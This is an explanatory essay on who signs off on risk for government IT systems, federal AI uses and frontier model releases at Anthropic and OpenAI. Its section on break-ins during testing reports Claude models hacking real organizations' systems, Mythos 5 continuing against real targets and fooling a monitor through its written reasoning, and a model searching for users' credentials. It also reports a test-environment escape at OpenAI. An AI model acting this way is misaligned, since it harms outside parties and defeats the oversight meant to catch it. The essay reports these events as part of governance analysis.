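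The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* keeps much of NIST's existing framework. A chart in it matches the construct's phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) to NIST's seven steps. Authorization corresponds to "onboard", so there is still a decision to authorize. The main change is a promise to gather better evidence for that decision, faster. Carroll thinks the construct will help cloud applications most and do little for newcomers trying to find an authorizing official.

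By June 2026 the department had little progress to show. Kirsten Davies, Arrington's successor, said it was already overhauling the framework and would make reuse of authorizations a foundation of it, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. But in an interview at the same conference, reported in SIGNAL's *DOW CIO Highlights a ‘Common Sense’ Approach for the Military’s Technology* (2026), she said the department still had to identify what needed an overhaul.

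Davies did sign one substantial set of rules, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on September 8. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the rules encourage developers to use AI but treat the code it writes as unverified. That code must go through the same security tests as any other, and a person must approve AI-made changes to anything critical for security or safety. Developers remain "fully accountable" for the result and must record which models and versions they used, so that risk assessors can trace them later. As AI writes more of the code, changes awaiting human approval could easily form another queue.

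### The Army's "very high risk" memo

In the fall of 2025, an authorizing official's blunt opinion of the Army's unfinished Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) system became public. NGC2 is a network that the Army is building to connect soldiers, vehicles, sensors and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract for a prototype, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners. Anduril said it had the prototype working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract.

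On September 5 Gabriele Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk" because an adversary could probably gain lasting access without being noticed. Chiulli was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer and the prototype's authorizing official, according to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system did not log what users did. It also hosted outside applications that the Army had never assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed review.

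These are serious failings in a network that holds classified information, and better paperwork would not have fixed them. Chiulli also blamed the pace of the project. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes him describing a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement could be true and still not answer the memo, which was largely about access across the combined system and about other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and fixing vulnerabilities, and that the Army had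 worked through them with the developer, according to Collins (2025). He added that most fixes took days or weeks and that one application still needed work, according to Particle.news' summary of the coverage, *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*.

The press accounts don't report whether Chiulli granted, limited or refused an authorization. The Army kept testing the prototype with soldiers almost every month. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December Congress was considering a bill that would hold back half of the program's funds until the Army reported on it. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the network's shared data layer as it expands across the force, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

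By August 2026 security looked considerably better. Officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that every application now went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before joining the network, and that the Army had excluded vendors that couldn't meet its requirements. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while staff investigated, as supporters of continuous monitoring say such tools can do.

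However, nearly all of this comes from the Army and its contractors. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) examined the network's schedule and costs. It cited an early 2026 Army test report that postponed a review of system vulnerabilities until future events. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

Chiulli had a big advantage over the FedRAMP staff who reviewed GCC High because he wrote his memo while the network was a prototype with few users. The Army could still repair it without taking anything away from soldiers who relied on it. The memo doesn't seem to have hurt his career, since the Army later listed him as its acting chief information officer.

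### Speed and the gate

People who want faster approvals argue that waiting is dangerous too. Carroll's most striking evidence is a podcast in which Bryon Kroger, a former intelligence officer, said he believed that bad software had led to civilian deaths while fixes for known problems sat waiting for an ATO. This is one man's recollection, without a date or place, and Kroger has an interest in the subject, having coined the term "continuous ATO" and later founded Rise8, which helps government agencies obtain them. But the mechanism is believable, and delaying a fix that soldiers need by months could certainly lead to deaths.

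Army leaders make a broader version of the argument. One said in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* that the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough". Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested NGC2, told Axios it would "take forever" to build the whole system and then take it apart for security scans. An Amazon employee told Carroll that long authorizations keep the company's more secure designs from reaching its government customers.

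The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, once proposed dropping security approval before deployment and instead fining vendors if something went wrong. Even Carroll, the process's most thorough critic, rejects this because a fine can't recover stolen secrets or undo a failed mission. *Stewards of Mission Risk* would presumably agree. The NGC2 case is another reason to keep some check before soldiers depend on a system, because a fast-moving team of well-regarded companies had built a classified network without basic limits on who could read what.

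The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Carroll wants officials to require a short list of critical controls before deployment and to handle the rest through constant testing. Almost any such list would include access limits and activity logs, and an assessor can check for both fairly quickly. Speed matters most for repairs to software that people already use, because each week of review leaves a known problem in place. A strict check is easiest to justify for a new system that nobody depends on yet, because waiting usually does less harm and an official can still refuse.

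## How federal agencies approve AI models for their own use

Suppose the agency with the benefits database adds an AI model that reads each claim and recommends whether to pay it. The system could pass every security check even if the model wrongly recommends denying thousands of claims. The authorization to operate was designed for deciding whether a system is secure, so the agency has to decide separately whether the model behaves acceptably.

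The two decisions overlap in places. If a claimant can get a claim approved by hiding an instruction to the model in a document, the agency has both a security flaw and a badly behaved model. In August 2025 NIST proposed control overlays for AI systems, which adapt its standard catalog of controls to particular kinds of system. The proposal covered generative AI assistants, predictive models, AI agents working alone or together, and the work of AI developers. Overlays like these should help assessors who now ask AI projects for documents that make no sense for a model. But they are meant to secure the system, so they mostly wouldn't cover a model that treats claimants unfairly when nobody is attacking it.

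Another approach is to assess a model's behavior as part of the authorization itself. In *Toward a responsible and ethical authorization to operate*, Pittman and Schaefer (2025) describe an assessment instrument they developed as consultants to bring principles of ethical and responsible AI into the ATO decision. They built it because assessors have established norms for security but no standard framework for ethics. The approach is attractive because one official would see evidence on both security and ethics before signing. However, the paper is a case study by the instrument's designers, so it is weak evidence on whether using the instrument changes what officials approve. Pittman and Schaefer also leave continuous monitoring to a future version, which is a significant limitation when vendors replace their models every few months.

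### OMB's rules for high-impact AI

OMB chose to keep the two decisions separate. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set the current rules for how agencies use AI. This memo from OMB director Russell Vought, usually called M-25-21, replaced one from the Biden administration. According to a footnote, accepting the risk of an AI use "is separate from, and does not supersede," the authorization of information systems, so the benefits agency would need both.

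The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes are high-impact when AI plays that role, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, hiring federal employees and deciding who gets benefits. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

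Before deploying high-impact AI, the agency must test it in a way that reflects how people will use it. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can send it queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results, though the second method relies heavily on the vendor's honesty. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment. The last item is risk acceptance, "supported by a signature from the individual accepting the risk", who must receive the reviewer's comments before signing.

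After deployment, the agency has to monitor the AI, train the staff who use it, and give people a way to appeal decisions where appropriate. If the agency can't meet the minimum practices, it must stop using the AI.

This process resembles an ATO, but a different sort of person signs. Circular A-130 requires a senior official to authorize a system. For AI uses, OMB tells agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk, and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the mission's outcome. At the benefits agency, that might be the head of the claims office. She would understand a wrongly denied claim better than the chief information officer does, but she also has a backlog to clear and probably asked for the model. The main protection against these incentives to approve is the independent reviewer, who can only comment.

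The chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI within the agency, can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular application and may not delegate that power. The officer must first find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary, and certify each year that the waiver is still valid. Since the risk-acceptance signature is part of the impact assessment, a chief AI officer could apparently waive the assessment and the signature together, although the waiver would then identify the officer as the person responsible, in place of whoever would have signed.

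The memo makes some large exceptions. A small, short pilot is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices, and the memo does not cover AI in national security systems at all.

M-25-21 still seems to be in force, since agencies were basing new policies on it as late as fall 2026. OMB has added a separate memo on "unbiased AI" principles for systems agencies buy, according to ExecutiveGov.

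### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, a year after the memo, to put the minimum practices in place. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and got very uneven answers. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security (DHS), and Health and Human Services had neither replied nor posted updated inventories. DHS had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, though it had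 known about the deadline for a year.

OMB's consolidated inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445 are high-impact. According to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's file, agencies reported that they had completed pre-deployment testing for 45 of the high-impact uses and were still working on it for 82. They left the other 318 blank. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires answers only for uses in full deployment, and many of the 445 were pilots or still in development. The blanks are therefore less worrying than the 82 unfinished tests, which are supposed to be completed before deployment. Only 16 of the high-impact uses had an established way to appeal.

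FedScoop described just one waiver in use. The Energy Department had waived independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. But the department did not classify the tool as high-impact, so it probably didn't need the waiver.

Agencies can avoid the requirements without a waiver by deciding that a use is not high-impact, so the lack of waivers does not show that they were meeting the requirements. Agencies had done this for 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many said the AI was not a "principal basis" for any decision. Around the deadline, the Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Some of these decisions are surely right, since a document assistant might not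 be used to make decisions about anyone. But once an official relabels a use, the requirements no longer apply unless the chief AI officer chooses to revisit the decision, whereas a waiver needs that officer's approval and is reviewed every year.

OPM has encouraged agencies to use the "high-impact" label sparingly. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OPM advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. OPM added that human oversight alone does not exempt a use. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool that summarizes candidates and makes recommendations will strongly influence who gets hired. OPM's reading is defensible if officials actually do the independent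 review, but a manager with 500 applications is unlikely to, because the AI was meant to save that work.

DHS has gone further with a directive that took effect in September 2026. It lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including the ban on improper large-scale surveillance (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the directive can't override M-25-21. But Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out that the waivers don't expire and that DHS doesn't have to notify Congress or the public about them.

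Outsiders can learn only so much from the inventories. GAO found in February that DHS's inventory contained the required information (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026), but the entries give little detail on how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS has not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. OMB's form has fields for whether a use has an ATO and for testing, impact assessment and independent review, but none for who accepted the risk, so the public can't see who signed for the agency.

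### Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, entered the government through several approvals by different agencies. An early warning came in November 2024, when the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed several language models and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with the others, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relied largely on unnamed sources. The Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok during the Biden administration. People familiar with that decision said that Grok had weak guardrails and that xAI had done too little red teaming and made the training data hard to trace.

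In July 2025, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X. The same month, the Pentagon's AI office gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and similar ones to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. GSA paused its own plans to offer Grok to agencies. It told FedScoop that it applied the same due diligence to every provider and that a model's absence was not final. The White House then wanted Grok back on GSA's purchasing schedule as soon as possible, according to an internal GSA email that WIRED obtained and Particle.news described in *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*.

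In September, GSA (2025) announced that Grok would be available to agencies for $0.42 per agency. According to Particle.news' *GSA Clears xAI’s Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal*, GSA's safety team had already tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 and found Grok 4 suitable under the agency's guidelines.

A GSA team studying AI later reached a much less favorable conclusion. It wrote that Grok's safety failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and sent its report to the agency's leaders. GSA kept Grok off USAi, a site where federal employees try out different models, largely because of safety concerns. But The Wall Street Journal reported that GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on the site, so the site displayed the logo without offering the model. Josh Gruenbaum, a GSA official, responded that the agency had evaluated Grok rigorously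 and followed its established procedures.

These two GSA findings may not conflict. "Unguarded configurations" presumably means the model without the extra instructions and filters that products normally have, and Grok 4 could be unsafe without them but acceptable once they are added. A test of the exact version that federal employees get would be the useful evidence, but GSA doesn't appear to have published one.

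The team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, sent memos to superiors questioning whether Grok met government ethics standards. Johnson left in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. That month the Pentagon signed an agreement that gave Grok access to classified systems, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board. xAI did not comment to The Wall Street Journal, but said elsewhere that it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*.

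Grok and ChatGPT went live on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, on August 31, 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that both had cleared Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. This clearance means the Pentagon trusts the environment to store and process such data. It does not resolve the concerns in Johnson's memos or the GSA report, which were about how Grok responds to harmful requests.

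None of these accounts names an official who accepted the risk of Grok's behavior, and quite possibly nobody had to. The memo's requirements apply to particular uses of AI, not to models. OMB lets agencies report common uses, such as drafting documents, summarizing reports and writing code, as a group, so an agency can give a chatbot to its whole staff without an impact assessment as long as no important decision is based mainly on the output. The memo doesn't cover Grok's classified work. The staff who tested the model's behavior could warn their superiors, as Fryer did at HealthCare.gov, but no official had to sign a document after reading their findings.

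The Pentagon did turn away one model, Anthropic's Claude, but over its contract terms. In the NSA's review, Claude had not raised the concerns that Grok did. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on allowing any lawful use, which xAI had accepted. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to stop using its products. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that this was illegal.

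There is no public evidence that Grok has caused serious harm inside the government, and it has some legitimate uses. Officials found it good at playing an adversary in war games, for example. Its competitors have problems too. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies through an authorized ChatGPT service weeks after one of them was involved in an autonomous cyberattack. According to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026), GAO reported in November 2026 that its investigators had obtained detailed plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Grok may not have been uniquely unsafe, which is a reason to ask every vendor the same question about how its models behave before agencies deploy them.

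## Who signs for a model release at Anthropic

No official had to sign a statement accepting the risk of how Grok behaves before it reached federal employees. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, two people make that kind of decision. Under the company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed its models' risks adequately and whether it can go ahead with developing or releasing them. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024.

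The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It would not cover a model that wrongly denied thousands of benefit claims.

### From the tests to the approval

The main document is the Risk Report, which does roughly the job of a federal authorization package. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write the report. They must cover what each model can do, how it behaves, which safeguards are in place and how well they work, and how much risk remains. They must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, which is close to the risk acceptance in an authorization memo. Other employees then look for gaps and weak methods in the report, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

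The report and the comments go to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make "the ultimate determination". After approving the report, they send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal comments. The trust is a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

A federal official signs for one system on the basis of one package, but a Risk Report isn't tied to a particular release. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskiest internal ones. Models released between reports get a system card. If Anthropic determines that a new public model is significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve "relevant" release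 decisions, but the policy doesn't define which ones are relevant.

Neither signer is independent of the product. Amodei runs the company that builds and sells the models, so he is in effect both system owner and authorizing official, and the specialists who write the report work for him. Government authorizing officials normally have some stake in the mission too, but their agencies don't earn revenue from the systems they approve.

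### What the board, the trust and the staff can do

The board and the trust hear about most decisions after the two executives have made them. They have to approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. Requiring a second approval here is sensible, since a company in a race will find that argument easy to accept. But someone has to decide whether the argument played a major role, and that decision probably falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include interpreting the policy.

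The trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. The policy gives the trust no general power to stop a release.

At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and everyone with regular clearance gets a lightly redacted version. An employee who thinks the company has broken the policy can complain anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. Complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all complaints, and Anthropic promises to protect the people who make them from retaliation.

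A complaint about noncompliance is of little use to someone who thinks the signers followed the procedure but reached the wrong answer. That person's best chance to object is through the internal feedback on the report, which the signers receive before they decide and the board receives afterwards. At HealthCare.gov, by contrast, there is no good evidence that Fryer's recommendation to deny authorization reached Tavenner. No employee at Anthropic can block a release by refusing to endorse it, but objections could still matter a good deal there, since Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest internal models could be released safely.

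### How the policy changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's signers had to follow something closer to a rule. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, required the company to show either that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability or that the matching safeguards were in place. If the company could not install the safeguards at once, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

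Version 3.0 dropped the promise to keep risk acceptable regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now lists safeguards that it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay its most capable models in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over other developers.

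In federal terms, Anthropic moved from something like CMS's strict guide to something like NIST's framework, which leaves the choice to the official. The research organization GovAI reviewed the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but it worried that other developers would use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own promises. It also pointed out that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

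Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. The trust got its powers over outside review on April 29, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). In May the company rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and in July it rewrote its threshold for automated research. In July it also stopped giving the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance, because some of the information had become too sensitive.

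The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose these changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore also propose redefining that threshold. An agency official has no such influence over NIST's list of controls. Anthropic publishes every revision with an explanation, and some of its early definitions were hard to apply, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a revision clarifies a definition or just suits the company.

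### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided to give only selected partners access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, mainly for defensive security work. It withheld the model from the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This is much like an authorizing official allowing a system to run but capping the number of users.

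The policy doesn't seem to have required this. It has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for hacking, and the change log doesn't show that one was removed. On April 2 the company had clarified that it could pause development or release even when the policy didn't require it. So the restriction on Mythos Preview, probably the clearest case of Anthropic giving up sales for safety, came from its executives' judgment. That reflects well on them, but future executives could decide differently without breaking any rule.

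The policy makes the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer answerable for a decision like this, but does not require either to publish a signed statement. One remaining risk was that Mythos Preview sometimes acted recklessly. Anthropic later recalled that in one case it used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. Another risk was theft. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the model as capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its defenses, moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. This was a bit like a plan of action and milestones, with the useful addition that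 people had to finish before resuming their normal work.

No rule set out what would justify a wider release, or when Anthropic had to reconsider. Customers can now use Claude Fable 5, which has filters that block prohibited hacking, while selected partners get Claude Mythos 5 without those filters.

### Mythos 5.2 and the biology threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic had already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold in its September system card. The higher threshold covers new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded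 team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only a few hundred, to take such a weapon from design to deployment.

Again the policy leaves the judgment to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Even if Mythos 5.2 is below the higher threshold, it has presumably reached the lower one, so there is still a risk that someone will use it to make a known weapon. Anthropic relies on filters, controls on who may bypass them, and rewards for people who report ways around them. It concedes that it can't guarantee these measures will stop attackers who keep adapting.

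Crossing the higher threshold would not have barred the model's release either. Anthropic would have had to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them. The stricter standard, under which even a well-resourced group would be unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model, is only a recommendation to the industry.

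The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is hard to answer because nobody can test the real outcome. The company has to infer it from smaller tasks, and a model might go from helpful to sufficient between one release and the next. The tests can also become too easy. In February, when Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not readily do the work of its entry-level researchers, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had maxed out most of the relevant tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

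The judgment on Mythos 5.2 has no expiry date. Anthropic must revisit the subject in its next Risk Report or when it releases a significantly more capable model, and the trust can ask for an outside review before then. But the policy lists no events, such as a serious failure of the filters, that would automatically send the decision back to the signers.

### The break-ins during testing

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of real organizations. The company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. As is standard for these tests, the models were running without the cyber filters that the public versions have.

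Anthropic's routine monitoring did not find the incidents. The company started looking only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped from a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reading old test records on July 23, stopped all hacking tests that day, and had identified three incidents by July 24. The earliest dated from April. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found some that the first search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January. Before July, the company had generally run automated checks on only a sample of such records, after the tests had finished.

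Anthropic regularly runs tests like these before releasing a model, so some of the best evidence of misbehavior may have been unread in its own files when the executives approved Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. HealthCare.gov also opened before MITRE had finished its report, but CMS at least knew that the report was missing.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In its September assessment, it changed its mind and admitted that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but when researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints that the targets were real, it mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent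 for two newer models. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

In response to the discovery, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. By the end of August it had restarted the tests and most of the training, with a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to break out as they happen. But its July and August posts don't mention a new decision on whether Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7 should stay in use.

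That is defensible for Opus 4.7, since ordinary users don't ask it to attack anything and the public version has safeguards that the tests lacked. The case is weaker for Mythos 5, which behaved worst and is used by partners without cyber filters. On August 31 Anthropic was still writing safety practices for those partners. A federal official who learned that an authorized system had broken into other people's computers would have to review the authorization immediately, even if the official then left it in place. Anthropic may well have discussed whether to withdraw Mythos 5, but its policy did not require anyone to record a decision to keep it available.

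### METR's six evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic announced on October 15 that this access had begun (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors a month after Anthropic's announcement.

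This was an improvement on the previous terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR using only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

It is less certain how narrow the redactions will be. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August, unpaid, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. But METR also reported, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.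 Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least tell readers that the redactions existed and which conclusions depended on the redacted material. The work started two months before the October announcement, so later reports may be less heavily redacted.

The redactions matter because a doubling in the pace of progress, if AI plausibly caused much of it, is one way a model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it, any Risk Report with significant redactions must have an outside review. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company called a factor above two plausible in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks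 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the question was so close.

Some critics doubt that METR can be much of a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the October announcement that METR has too few staff, that they are too close to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. The comparison with bank supervisors overstates METR's independence, since a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave.

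Like METR, a federal assessor can't block a system. Nor is it necessarily more independent than METR, since Microsoft hired the assessors who examined GCC High. METR has one clear advantage because it publishes its findings, while the public usually sees a federal assessment only after a scandal or an audit.

The federal assessor has the advantage that the authorizing official is supposed to have the assessment before signing. METR published its reviews of the August Risk Report in October and November, when the models it covered had been in use for months. Under the policy, the board and the trust receive a Risk Report only after the executives have approved it, and a formal outside reviewer receives it within a week of them. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

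Working inside the company should help with timing, since evaluators no longer have to wait for a finished report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is still training it or using it internally. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator itself, but Anthropic's incidents support its argument, since METR's staff could now read test records that used to go unread. If they find something alarming, they can tell the executives and eventually the public, but the policy doesn't require the executives to answer them before approving a release.

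## Who signs for a model release at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive (Sam Altman) or someone he designates makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks and making deployment go/no-go decisions". At Anthropic, by contrast, two executives share the decision to release a model.

That is close to the wording of a federal authorization, but Altman can delegate the decision itself, which is one of the few things a federal authorizing official cannot delegate.

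The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI uses it to track three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research.

### The advisers and the board

Before a release that the framework covers, staff test the model for these capabilities and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. A model rates "High" if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It rates "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

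Staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which describes the safeguards, how well they work, the residual risk and any weaknesses in the evidence. The two reports serve the same purpose as an authorization package, but neither has to include a dated list of repairs, and approvals don't expire. OpenAI promises to reassess if it finds that a safeguard isn't working, or if it changes the terms of a release enough to make the reports out of date. Those promises are similar to NIST's event triggers.

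Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or advise that the safeguards are inadequate and suggest better ones. Altman can reject its advice. He can also decide without it, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. It also appoints the members for one-year terms, so someone who kept recommending against releases might not be reappointed.

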